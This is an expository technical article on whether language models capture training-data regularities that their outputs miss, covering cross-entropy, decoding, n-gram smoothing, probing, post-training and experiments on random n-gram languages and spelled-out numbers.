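# Whether large language models capture statistical structure that is in their training data but not in their outputs

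## What the training data contains, what the model learns and what it says

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of writing to predict text piece by piece. Counting which verb tenses follow which years in such a collection shows roughly when it was gathered. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) did this for the training data of the open model OLMo2 and arrived at 2023 or 2024, and the text does run to December 2023. But when they directly asked two sizes of OLMo2 for the current year, before any training as an assistant, the answers averaged 2011 and 2016.

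The regularity was in the text, where a simple count could find it, but the answers did not show it. To find where it was lost, we need to distinguish four things. The training corpus is the text a model learns from, which statisticians treat as a sample from a wider distribution of text that nobody observes in full. The model probabilities are the numbers the network assigns to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The internal states are the vectors, often thousands of numbers long, that the network computes between reading its input and giving those probabilities. The output is the text a program generates from the probabilities. Many accounts fail to distinguish some of these. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) complains that machine-learning texts routinely use the same letter P for the unknown law of the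 language, the observed frequencies of the corpus and the fitted model.

The last step, turning probabilities into text, can also lose information. Suppose that in a corpus "the committee" is followed by "was" three-quarters of the time and "were" a quarter of the time, and that a model matches these proportions exactly. Random sampling from the model's probabilities will produce "were" in a quarter of cases, while greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, will never produce it. Lowering the temperature, which sharpens the probabilities before sampling, makes "were" rarer but still possible. At temperature 0.5, the program squares both probabilities and rescales them, so 0.75 and 0.25 become 0.9 and 0.1.

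Deployed systems also commonly use top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens that together hold, say, 95 per cent of the probability and drops the rest. Aboulalaâ explains that if implausible tokens hold 3 per cent of the probability at each step, a 500-token text sampled without this cutoff will almost certainly contain at least one, and everything after it builds on the mistake. The cutoff is sensible, but it also removes rare continuations whose frequency the model has learned correctly.

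### Next-token training and its loss

During training, the network processes a stretch of the corpus and, at each position, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, about 0.69 if it was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's parameters, often billions of them, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with the next batch of text. The probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Lowering the average next-token loss is therefore equivalent to raising the probability the network assigns to the corpus.

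What the loss measures comes out in three lines of algebra. Take one context, let p(x) be the share of cases in which the data continues with token x, and let q(x) be the model's probability for x. The average loss, known as the cross-entropy, is

L = −Σ p(x) log q(x).

Now −log q(x) equals −log p(x) + log [p(x)/q(x)]. Multiplying by p(x) and summing over all tokens gives

L = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)].

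The left-hand sum is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the next token is even to someone who knows the exact frequencies. The right-hand sum is the KL divergence from the data to the model, which is never negative and is zero only when p and q are equal. For "the committee", the entropy is 0.56. A model that gave "was" and "were" a probability of one half each would have a loss of 0.69, of which 0.13 is KL divergence. The same result holds for whole texts if one averages over contexts, weighting each by how often it occurs.

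Training can reduce only the divergence, because it cannot change the entropy. A model with zero divergence from the wider distribution of text would reproduce every regularity in it. Real models do not reach zero because the corpus is only a sample, the network may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training stops after a limited time. The remaining divergence may be uneven across contexts. Each context is weighted by its frequency, so a model can be badly wrong in a rare context while barely increasing the loss.

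### What a weak pattern is worth

If a regularity affects one token in 10,000 and learning it saves 0.3 nats on that token, it lowers the average loss by 0.3 × 1/10,000, or 0.00003 nats. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. Saving 0.3 nats means giving the right token, on average, about 1.35 times the probability it would otherwise get.) *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) equated a rise of 0.05 nats in one small model's loss on general text with a drop of roughly 2 per cent on standard tasks. The regularity changes the loss by less than a thousandth of that amount, so the training signal for learning it is correspondingly weak.

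The evidence for the pattern is nevertheless strong. Someone who suspected it and looked only at the relevant tokens would gain an average of 0.3 nats of evidence from each occurrence. Thirty occurrences, or about 300,000 tokens of text, would favour the pattern by e⁹, or about 8,000 to one, and a corpus of a trillion tokens contains a hundred million occurrences. A neural network trained on the same data faces a different problem, because its parameters have to fit every pattern in the corpus at once, whereas the person counting has already chosen where to look.

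Gu and colleagues show that a small model can fail to learn facts repeated thousands of times in training when other text competes for its capacity. They generated biographies of invented people, each with five attributes such as birth city and employer, mixed them into ordinary web text and trained models from scratch. When 320,000 biographies made up a fifth of the training text, a model with 70 million parameters could complete almost none of the facts, even after training on each biography about 3,000 times. Accuracy climbed steadily only once the share passed 30 per cent. They explain this by comparing training to packing a knapsack, in which limited capacity goes wherever one more unit of it lowers the loss most, so the model learns the web text instead of biographies that appear below a certain frequency.

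One of their follow-up experiments supports this reading. With a 410-million-parameter model and 1.28 million biographies, discarding half the biographies raised accuracy on the full set from near zero to 37 per cent, because each remaining biography then appeared twice as often. The threshold also falls with model size, roughly as a power law. "Not learned" therefore applies only to a model of a given size after a given training run, and a larger model may well learn what a smaller one missed.

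### Count models and smoothing

The simplest learner to compare with a network is a count model, which estimates probabilities from frequencies in the corpus. An n-gram model estimates the probability of a word from the n − 1 words before it, so a bigram model (n = 2) uses only the previous word. *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition* describes how to calculate a bigram probability by dividing the number of times the second word follows the first by the number of times the first word occurs. A corpus of three sentences is enough to illustrate this: "the cat sat", "the cat ran" and "the dog sat".

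| Previous word | Next word | Count | Raw estimate | With add-one smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | cat | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| the | dog | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| cat | sat | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| cat | ran | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| dog | sat | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| dog | ran | 0 of 1 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

The raw estimate for "ran" after "dog" is zero, which makes "the dog ran" impossible. One such sentence in new text would make the average loss infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Smoothing fixes this by moving some probability to pairs that the corpus lacks. Add-one smoothing adds 1 to every count before dividing. There are six possible next tokens here (five words and an end-of-sentence mark), so "ran" after "dog" gets (0 + 1)/(1 + 6), or 0.14. Pairs that do appear in the corpus can lose probability as a result, and "cat" after "the" falls from 0.67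 to 0.33. Adding 1 is far too much with so little data, and a smaller constant would distort the table less.

*The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks* (Malagutti, Buinovskij and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding a constant to n-gram counts is formally equivalent to label smoothing, a method of training neural networks that spreads a little of the target probability over all tokens.

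Smoothing cannot solve the problem of having too many contexts to count. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs and more than 10²³ sequences of five, and nearly all of the longer sequences are missing from any corpus. Aboulalaâ explains that a network gets around this by mapping contexts with similar continuations to nearby internal vectors, so that an observation in one context carries over to others that never occurred in training. This is a large advantage on ordinary language, but it can be a handicap when a regularity holds for one exact string and fails for similar ones, because the network may blur a distinction that counts would preserve.

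### Probes, and what they can prove

A model's internal states may encode a regularity that its output probabilities do not show, and there is a theoretical reason to look for it there. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (Zhang, Li and Griffiths, 2024) starts from the observation that predicting the next item well requires only a summary of the earlier ones, provided the summary keeps all the information relevant to the next one. For tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, the number of heads and the number of tosses are enough, and the order is irrelevant. A network that predicts such tosses perfectly must therefore encode something equivalent to an estimate of the bias, a hidden variable that shaped the data but does not appear in it.

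To test whether a real network's internal states encode a property, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property y from an internal state h. A linear probe computes y = g(Wh + b), where g is a fixed function and researchers fit W and b on labelled examples. High accuracy on new examples means that the probe can read the property from the state.

The standard worry is that the probe, rather than the language model, has learned the property. The model's internal states retain much of the input, and a flexible enough probe can compute from them whatever could be computed from the input directly. A probe for parts of speech could memorise that "table" is usually a noun. To check for this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and training the same kind of probe to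 predict these labels. The language model cannot encode the random labels, so any success must come from what the probe has learned. Selectivity is the paper's term for the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the random one. A probe that scored 95 per cent on parts of speech and 90 per cent on random labels would be very weak evidence that the model encodes parts of speech.

Linear probes were more selective than multilayer probes at similar accuracy on parts of speech, which is one argument for keeping probes simple. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probing needs baselines but objected to the control task. In that task a word keeps the same random label wherever it occurs, so "love" cannot have one label as a noun and another as a verb, and the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. That makes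 it an odd baseline for a task where context matters.

Zhang and colleagues used linear probes for this reason, and they also tested whether the probes were working from a stored copy of the sequence. In small networks trained on sequences of random numbers, probes on the state at the tenth number estimated the summary statistics well. They recovered the tenth number exactly but the other nine only roughly, so they were probably not relying on a stored copy.

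A successful probe does not show whether the network uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a network's internal state can contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. Researchers can test for use by erasing the direction in the state that the probe relies on and checking whether behaviour changes (amnesic probing), or by transplanting that part of the state from one input to another (activation patching). If erasure changes nothing, the network may still have a second copy of the information elsewhere. A failed probe is even harder to interpret. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a negative result as weak evidence of absence, since it shows only that a linear probe could not find the property at the chosen point in the network.

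Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, used probes to track information from internal states to answers in models that accept images. They showed the models a scene of cubes, spheres and cylinders and asked for a one-word answer to whether it contained a particular object. A linear probe on the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B could identify whether the object was large or small with 89 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was 56 per cent, where guessing gives 50, when the probe used only the scores of the two leading answers, "yes" and "no", and 81 per cent when it used the scores of the several dozen highest-scoring tokens. Because the information came from a picture in the prompt rather than the training corpus, the experiment is evidence about what models express, not what they learn. But it does show that the probabilities contain far more information than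 a reader can see in the one-word answer.

### Post-training and the meaning of the probabilities

A base model is trained only to predict the next token of its corpus. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training, usually in two steps. They first train it on instructions paired with good replies, then on replies it generates itself, using rewards from a scoring model or an automatic check. Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that post-training changes what the model's probabilities estimate.

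Their example is a biased coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. Three models can have the same information about this coin and still give different outputs. A model of text should give "heads" the probability with which writers put that word in that place, which may differ from 70 per cent because people do not report events in proportion to how often they happen. A model meant to predict the toss correctly should put all its probability on "heads", because always answering heads is right 70 per cent of the time, whereas answering heads at random in 70 per cent of cases is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of the time. A model asked for the chance of heads should put its probability on the reply "70 per cent".

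Training on example replies also minimises cross-entropy, so the algebra above applies with the curated replies in place of the corpus. Training on rewards is different because each reward scores a single reply, not a distribution. The average reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the best reply, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. If the penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence from the new model to the earlier one, the best achievable distribution is the earlier one multiplied by e^(reward/β) and rescaled to sum to 1. For example, if two replies have earlier probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and rewards of 1 and 0, then with β = 0.5 the first reply's probability rises to about 0.95. The new probabilities still depend on the earlier ones, but they are no longer estimates of frequencies in text.

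The wording of a prompt can cause the same switch. After "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should match how often writers continue that way. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to follow that phrase, the ideal probability of "are" is close to 1, provided "are" is the most common continuation. Wagner and Abend think these two probabilities should differ, whereas earlier research had treated a gap between them as a fault in the model.

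Their argument is about ideal models, which real ones only approximate. They concede, for example, that the probabilities assistants state in words are often poorly calibrated, meaning that they do not match how often the assistant turns out to be right. Still, the argument implies that a mismatch between an assistant's probabilities and the frequencies in its training corpus is not, by itself, evidence that the base model failed to learn those frequencies. To establish that, one has to test the base model.

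### Four explanations

If a regularity in the training data does not appear in a model's output, there are four possible explanations, and they predict different measurements. Different explanations can be true of different regularities in the same model.

1. The model did not learn it. In the contexts that matter, the base model's probabilities then lie further from the true frequencies than those of a count model built from the same corpus, no rewording of the prompt helps, and probes do no better than their controls.

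2. The model learned it but does not express it. The probabilities that follow a given prompt miss the regularity, yet a probe finds it in the internal states and an intervention there changes behaviour, or a different wording brings it out.

3. The regularity is present in the probabilities but not in typical outputs. Reading the probabilities directly, or drawing many samples without sharpening or cuts, is enough to reveal it.

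4. No learner could have recovered it. Sometimes the data are too few: ten tosses cannot tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Sometimes the computation is out of reach. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the case of a strong pseudorandom generator, a short program whose output no feasible algorithm can tell from chance without the secret key. A simple estimator that does recover the structure from the same corpus rules this explanation out. An estimator that fails does not confirm it, because its designer may have counted the wrong thing.

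## Random n-gram languages, where counting beats a transformer

Nobody knows the true next-word probabilities of English, so a test on ordinary text cannot show how much of a model's error was unavoidable. Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, avoided this problem by generating random n-gram languages, in which only the last n − 1 symbols (the history) affect the next one. They knew every probability in these languages exactly. They sampled a corpus from each language and measured how closely count models and neural networks recovered the probabilities. The networks they tested included transformers, the architecture behind almost all large language models.

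For the main test, they drew a separate next-symbol distribution for every possible history, so knowing what follows one history doesn't help predict what follows another. They drew these from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random probabilities that sum to one, with a parameter of 0.1, which usually concentrates the probability on a few symbols. Every history has a 1-in-40 chance of ending the string, so strings average about 40 symbols. They generated five languages for each combination of n (2, 4 or 6) and alphabet size (8, 12 or 16), and took 50,000 training strings, or about two million symbols, from each language.

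The count models included raw frequencies and several kinds of smoothing, and the scores below are for the best of them. A log-linear model adds up one learned weight for each symbol in each position of the history. A neural n-gram model turns the symbols of the history into learned vectors and passes them through a small network. The transformers followed the GPT-2 design, had 0.5 to 4 million parameters, and trained for ten passes over the training strings. Their task was also harder, because the other learners were given the correct n, while the transformers had to learn how much of the history was relevant.

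The score is the KL divergence from the language to the model over whole strings. Svete and colleagues estimated it on 30,000 test strings that did not occur in training. Sampling error can push a near-perfect score slightly below zero. Judging by their size, the scores are in bits (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

### Arbitrary probabilities

With n = 6, each history is five symbols long.

| Alphabet | Possible histories | Training symbols per history | Counting | Neural n-gram | Transformer | Log-linear |
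|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32,768 | 61 | 3.0 | 60.9 | 67.1 | 101.4 |
| 12 | 248,832 | 8 | 17.3 | 79.8 | 78.0 | 109.6 |
| 16 | 1,048,576 | 2 | 50.4 | 90.0 | 86.4 | 117.8 |

Counting gets worse as the alphabet grows because the same two million symbols are spread over far more histories. With eight symbols there are 8⁵, or 32,768, possible five-symbol histories, and about 61 observations of each. With sixteen there are 16⁵, or 1,048,576, and about two observations of each, which is far too few to estimate sixteen probabilities.

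The count models are nevertheless close to the best that any learner could do here. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, set out the standard result. If each history's probabilities come independently from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α, the predictor with the lowest expected loss gives symbol x the probability

(N(x) + α) / (N + αV),

where N(x) is the number of times x followed the history, N is the number of times the history occurred with a next symbol, and V is the alphabet size. This is a smoothed count, and the smoothing constants that Svete and colleagues tried included 0.1, the value behind the languages themselves. (The fixed chance of ending a string makes the match slightly inexact.) So most of the 50 at sixteen symbols comes from missing data, and no learner could have removed it. The transformers' own shortfall is the remaining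 36. At eight symbols the data are ample, and nearly all of the transformers' 67 is structure that they could have learned and did not.

The transformers learned very little of the languages' structure. By a rough calculation from the recipe, a model that ignored the history and gave every symbol the same probability would score about 79, 88 and 92 on these languages, not much worse than the transformers' 67, 78 and 86.

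Transformers did much better with shorter histories. At n = 2, counting and transformers both scored within half a bit of zero. At n = 4, counting scored −1.0, 0.2 and 1.9 on the three alphabets, and transformers scored 0.2, 4.7 and 11.0. A language with n = 4 and sixteen symbols has 4,096 histories, so these transformers could learn thousands of unrelated distributions reasonably well. They stopped doing so somewhere between 4,096 histories and the 32,768 of the easiest n = 6 case, although the histories also lengthened from three symbols to five.

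### Histories that share parameters

Ordinary language is rarely this arbitrary, because similar contexts tend to have similar continuations. To imitate this, Svete and colleagues built other languages from shared parts. Each symbol gets a random vector of sixteen numbers, and a history h is the vectors of its symbols laid end to end. One matrix E then turns every history into next-symbol probabilities:

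p(x | h) = softmax(E h)ₓ.

Softmax exponentiates a list of scores and rescales the results to sum to one. With n = 6 and sixteen symbols, a language built from these scores depends on about 1,500 numbers, while an arbitrary n-gram language has 15.7 million free probabilities. Histories with the same symbol in the same position share part of their scores, so each observation gives information about many histories.

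| n | Alphabets | Counting | Neural n-gram | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64, 128, 256 | 2.1, 3.4, 5.0 | 1.1, 2.0, 2.2 | 2.4, 5.0, 5.6 |
| 6 | 8, 12, 16 | 2.4, 2.5, 3.1 | 1.5, 1.4, 1.6 | 4.6, 2.8, 3.7 |
| 8 | 64, 128, 256 | 25.7, 55.0, 67.6 | 6.0, 9.1, 9.1 | 9.5, 14.7, 16.9 |
| 12 | 64, 128, 256 | 58.2, 74.1, 89.9 | 7.7, 9.9, 11.2 | 14.7, 22.8, 34.0 |

The transformers clearly beat counting at n = 8 and n = 12. But counting has the better average in all six settings with n = 4 or n = 6, which the paper's abstract does not mention. Most of those margins are small compared with the variation between the five languages in each setting, so several could fairly be called ties. The abstract also describes transformers as outperforming methods designed for n-gram languages. They do outperform the log-linear model, and counting at larger n, but the neural n-gram model had the best score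 in every row.

Counting does surprisingly well at n = 6. Svete and colleagues write that sharing makes no difference to the count models, but with sixteen symbols these models' score falls from 50 on the arbitrary languages to 3 on the shared ones. This is probably because the shared languages are much more predictable. With n = 6 and a matrix of rank 16 (the highest they used), the softmax inputs have a standard deviation of about 36, so one symbol usually gets nearly all the probability. The text then keeps returning to a small number of histories, and the counts for those histories grow large. The comparison between arbitrary and shared languages therefore changes predictability as well as sharing.

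A further set of languages supports this reading. In these, each symbol in each position contributes its own independent set of scores, with no sixteen-number vectors in between. The standard deviation at n = 4 is only about 1.7, so the text is far less predictable and counting does worse. Counting scored 16.8, 28.7 and 47.2 on alphabets of 64, 128 and 256, against 0.6, 6.9 and 35.0 for the transformers. Transformers therefore overtake counting when histories share parameters and the corpus is too small to count each history separately, rather than at a fixed n.

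### Representing and learning

The failure on arbitrary languages may seem surprising, because Svete and Cotterell had proved earlier the same year, in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (2024), that for any n-gram language there is a transformer that assigns every string exactly the right probability. The proof builds the transformer out of attention heads. A head computes a weight for each position so far and returns the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. In the construction, each of n − 1 heads puts all its weight on a different one of the last n − 1 symbols. The network combines the results into a vector with one entry for every possible history, which is 1 for the current history and 0 for all others. Multiplying this vector by the output matrix, which stores the log-probabilities for each history, selects those for the current one. A version with n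 − 1 layers of one head each also works, with each layer passing symbols one step further along.

In effect, the construction stores the whole probability table in the weights. For n = 6 and sixteen symbols, its final vector needs more than a million entries, whereas the trained transformers had 128. Those 128 numbers are more than enough to describe one distribution over sixteen symbols, but the network must still compute the right distribution for each history, and it had at most 4 million parameters for 15.7 million free probabilities. With eight symbols, a lack of parameters can't explain the transformers' errors, because the table has about 229,000 free probabilities and even the smallest transformers had twice as many parameters.

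The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that gradient descent will reach them from a random start. Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention with Markov*, found that training can fail even on a chain of 0s and 1s in which each symbol depends only on the one before (a first-order Markov chain). They proved that a one-layer transformer can always represent such a chain exactly. Let p be the probability that a 1 follows a 0, and q the probability that a 0 follows a 1. If p + q is greater than 1 and the model uses the same vector to read symbols and to predict them, there is also a bad local minimum, where the model predicts only the overall frequencies of 0s and 1s and no small change to its weights lowers the loss.

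With p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, for example, the model Makkuva and colleagues trained gave 1 a probability of p/(p + q), or about 0.38, after a 0, when the correct probability was 0.5. This error raises the loss by only about 0.05 nats per symbol. Using separate vectors for reading and predicting fixed the problem, as did adding layers. Svete and colleagues used separate vectors, so this problem does not explain their result. For chains with longer histories, however, Makkuva and colleagues found that extra layers did not help, and that the transformer learned the right probabilities only when they restricted its attention to a window of recent symbols.

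A more relevant obstacle seems to be that training often stalls for long periods before the loss suddenly drops. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) studied why in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*. They proved that, at least for very long sequences, the loss is almost flat around a transformer that correctly uses a shorter history than it needs. The gradient for each weight is an average of the model's prediction errors, each multiplied by how strongly the weight affects that prediction. If the model responds only to the last two symbols, for example, and its predictions are right on average given those two, the errors cancel out and the gradient vanishes.

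The experiment used n = 3, five symbols and a small transformer whose first layer had two heads. At first, both heads spread their attention evenly over all earlier symbols. After a plateau, both settled on the previous symbol, and the loss levelled off again at about the value for a bigram model. One head later moved to the symbol before that, and the loss fell to its final level.

Arbitrary languages make this kind of progress especially hard because knowing only part of the history helps so little. With n = 6 and eight symbols, a model that ignores the history scores about 79. By the same rough calculation, using two of the five preceding symbols would leave the score almost unchanged, three would bring it to about 77, and four to about 65. Almost all of the gain comes with the last symbol. The transformers' score of 67 is close to what a model using four symbols would get, although Svete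 and colleagues did not test whether the transformers were doing this. In a language with shared parameters, each symbol of the history makes its own contribution to the next-symbol scores, so using each additional symbol lowers the loss.

### Heads, layers and sparse attention

The theorem relies on either n − 1 heads or n − 1 layers, so Svete and colleagues varied both, giving each transformer 1 or n heads and 1 or n layers. They then fitted a linear regression on standardised variables to predict the KL divergence, where lower is better. More layers predicted a lower divergence (a coefficient of −0.33), as did more heads (−0.15), while a higher order n predicted a higher one (+0.63). Dense sharing, where symbols have vectors as in the table above, had the largest coefficient in magnitude, at −1.28.

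The experiment used models with twelve heads only at n = 12, where every model did worse, so the coefficient for heads is hard to interpret. Comparisons at a fixed n are clearer. At n = 8, transformers with one head and one layer scored 28, 65 and 70 on the three alphabets, while the best transformers scored between 10 and 17. At n = 4, the difference was only one to three bits.

The type of attention also affected the scores. Standard attention uses softmax, which gives every earlier position some weight, while sparsemax can set a weight to exactly zero. The theorem covers only sparse attention and hard attention, in which all the weight goes to the highest-scoring positions. On the shared languages with n = 8, transformers scored 14.5, 22.4 and 23.5 with softmax, and 9.5, 14.7 and 16.9 with sparsemax. At n = 12 and 256 symbols, they scored 48 with softmax and 34 with sparsemax. The transformer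 scores in the second table for n = 4, 8 and 12 are all from sparsemax transformers. Softmax transformers would still beat counting easily at n = 8 and n = 12, but they fall slightly further behind it at n = 4.

The regression also suggests that languages with higher entropy are easier to learn, with a small coefficient of −0.05. That finding needs more caution, because the experimenters did not set the entropy, which varied with the random draw. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) show in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* how badly such correlations can mislead. They trained networks on strings from random automata, machines that emit symbols as they move between states, and compared how often a symbol occurred with how well the networks learned it. When they did not control the symbol's frequency, the error at first rose with frequency, peaking near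 250 occurrences, because the automata that rarely produced the symbol were easier to learn. When they forced each corpus to contain a chosen number of occurrences, the error fell as frequency rose.

### Small models, little data and later work

The transformer had 4 million parameters and trained on two million symbols, both tiny by present standards. Training was also short, at about 3,900 updates (ten passes through 50,000 strings, in batches of 128). In Gu and colleagues' work, small models failed to memorise biographies that larger ones could learn, which is good reason to expect that a larger transformer or a longer run would learn the eight-symbol table. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment at a larger scale. More data would help counting too, although counting already has enough data at eight symbols.

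Most later work has asked instead whether a transformer can estimate a new random language from the prompt alone, which researchers call in-context learning. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, from early 2024, set up the task by drawing a new Markov chain for each training sequence, so the weights cannot store any one table and the model has to work out the probabilities from the symbols so far. The paper also found that a single layer does badly at this task. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) then showed that a fixed number of layers is enough to represent the solution for histories of any length, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reduced that number to two.

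D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on chains with five symbols and two-symbol histories. When the histories were unrelated, the trained models came close to the smoothed count above, which is the best possible predictor in that case. When histories with the same latest symbol had similar continuations, the models beat the smoothed count at every smoothing constant the researchers tried. They did so by also giving some weight to earlier places in the sequence where only part of the history matched.

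This does not overturn the earlier result, because there were only 25 histories and training ran for a million updates of 32 sequences each. Attention can also find earlier occurrences of a history in the prompt and count what followed them, whereas in the experiments of Svete and colleagues, gradient descent had to store the equivalent of those counts in the weights for thousands of histories at once.

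The newest in-context results also depend on shared structure. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) used sixteen symbols, each standing for a pair of hidden values that change independently of each other. The code linking pairs to symbols was new in every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, a count-based predictor that treats the symbols as unrelated lost 0.124 bits per symbol compared with using the true probabilities. Two-layer transformers did slightly worse, losing 0.143 and 0.134 bits in two runs. Eight-layer transformers trained on four times as many sequences lost 0.040 bits, close to the 0.038 lost by the ideal predictor, which is given the rules for building the languages but not the code.

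They also tested what happens when the expected structure is missing. They trained transformers on 64-symbol languages that all used the same code, then shuffled the symbols so that the two values a transformer would read off were no longer independent. In the harder of two cases, the transformer's loss was still 2.31 bits per symbol after 1,024 symbols. The ideal predictor for the original languages had a loss of 2.30, which they calculated would level off at about 2.24 however long the sequence became. A plain table of which symbol follows which doesn't depend on that structure, so its loss would fall towards zero with enough text.

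## Numbers written in words, and a pattern of threes that the model misses

In *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on patterns that fit in one short formula, whereas the hardest random n-gram languages had tens of thousands of unrelated distributions to store. Their language consists of the whole numbers from zero to two million spelled out in English, such as "forty six thousand seven hundred and seven". For each experiment they assigned a probability to every number, drew about 200,000 numbers from that distribution (a tenth of the size of the language), and trained a new model from scratch. The models followed the GPT-2 design, had 6.3 million parameters and treated each word as one token.

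They spelled the numbers out to make the task more like ordinary language. In digits, 3,140 and 301,040 look very different, but in words they differ mainly in the order of "hundred" and "thousand". Fewer than 1 per cent of the numbers that a trained model generated were malformed, so it had learned the grammar.

The uniform distribution gives every number the same probability. The linear one makes the probability rise in proportion to the number, and the binomial one puts nearly all of it close to one million. The other two are waves, in which the probability of x is proportional to

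1 + sin(2πx/T),

where T is the period. With T = 10, only the last digit matters, and numbers ending in 2 or 3 are about 40 times as likely as numbers ending in 7 or 8. With T = 3, only the remainder on division by 3 matters.

| Distribution | Score at first checkpoint | Final score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.228 | 0.004 | −98.3% |
| Wave, period 10 | 0.427 | 0.007 | −98.4% |
| Linear | 0.387 | 0.029 | −92.5% |
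| Binomial | 82.1 | 24.9 | −69.7% |
| Wave, period 3 | 0.688 | 0.732 | +6.4% |

The score estimates the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model on 10,000 test numbers. The binomial score stays high, which Ranga and colleagues attribute to the measure's sensitivity to probabilities near zero, but their plot shows the model's binomial curve following the true one closely. The period-3 model missed the pattern and gave neighbouring numbers almost equal probabilities, as if it had trained on the uniform distribution.

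### A histogram with three bins

A very simple calculation recovers the information from the training data. The formula gives weights of 1, 1.866 and 0.134 for remainders 0, 1 and 2, so the three classes have shares of about 0.333, 0.622 and 0.045. Counting the numbers with each remainder in a training set of 200,000 estimates each share s with a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/200,000), which is at most about 0.001. Spreading each estimated share evenly over the numbers in its class gives a complete model of the language, with an expected divergence of about 0.000005 nats.

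A uniform model has a far larger divergence:

0.622 × log(0.622/0.333) + 0.045 × log(0.045/0.333) ≈ 0.30 nats.

(The class with a share of one third contributes nothing.) The period-10 wave differs from uniform by almost the same amount, 0.31 nats, so learning either wave would have lowered the training loss about equally. A weak training signal therefore can't explain why the model learned one and missed the other.

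The reported divergence of 0.73 is an estimate. Ranga and colleagues averaged half the squared log ratio of the two probabilities and called this estimator unbiased. But Schulman (2020) calls it biased in *Approximating KL Divergence*, the post they cite for it. In his examples, the error is 0.2 per cent when the true divergence is 0.005 and 25 per cent when it is 0.5.

But bias alone doesn't explain the gap between 0.30 and 0.73. An exactly uniform model scores 0.21 if the test numbers follow the period-3 distribution, as the formula requires, and 0.74 if they are drawn evenly from the whole language. Because 0.74 is so close to the reported 0.73, Ranga and colleagues probably used an even test set, and their model was probably almost exactly uniform.

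In that case the 6 per cent rise needn't mean that the model got worse. On an even test set, a model that puts a tenth of its probability on malformed numbers but is otherwise uniform scores about 0.70, slightly better than one that puts none there. Early checkpoints make more grammatical mistakes, so this effect may have lowered their scores. The scores near zero are safer to interpret, because half the squared log ratio is small only when the two probabilities nearly agree.

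The histogram has an unfair advantage over the transformer, because someone chose to convert the words into numbers and sort them by remainder on division by 3. An analyst who didn't know to try 3 could test every divisor d from 2 to 100. Chance alone would make the shares for each divisor differ from even by about (d − 1)/400,000 nats, or 0.00025 at most, so 3 and its multiples would stand out at 0.30. But the analyst would still have to suspect that remainders matter. A count model that only tracked which word follows the last few words would capture almost none of the pattern, like the transformer.

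### Why threes are harder than tens

The last word of a number determines its units digit. If the last word is "twelve", the units digit is 2, and if it is "thousand", the units digit is 0. To learn the period-10 wave, the model only has to adjust how often each word comes last.

A number's remainder when divided by 3 depends on nearly every word in it. Since 100, 1,000 and 1,000,000 all leave a remainder of 1, multiplying by them doesn't change the remainder, so you can add up the remainders of the other number words. In "one hundred and fifty four thousand and twenty nine", the words "one", "fifty", "four", "twenty" and "nine" contribute 1, 2, 1, 2 and 0. The total is 6, so the number is divisible by 3. Using only part of the number is almost no help. If a model uses only the last three digits, the thousands could be anything from 0 to 1,999, and 667 of those values leave a remainder of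 0, 667 leave 1 and 666 leave 2.

The rule needs only a running total with three possible values, but it is hard to learn because a model gains nothing until it combines all the words correctly. Similarly, the transformers in the arbitrary n-gram languages gained almost nothing until they used the whole history.

The best-studied problem of this kind is parity, the task of determining whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so if the bits are random, the number of 1s in only part of the string doesn't correlate with it. Gradient descent works by strengthening whatever already correlates slightly with the right answer, and these partial counts give it nothing to strengthen.

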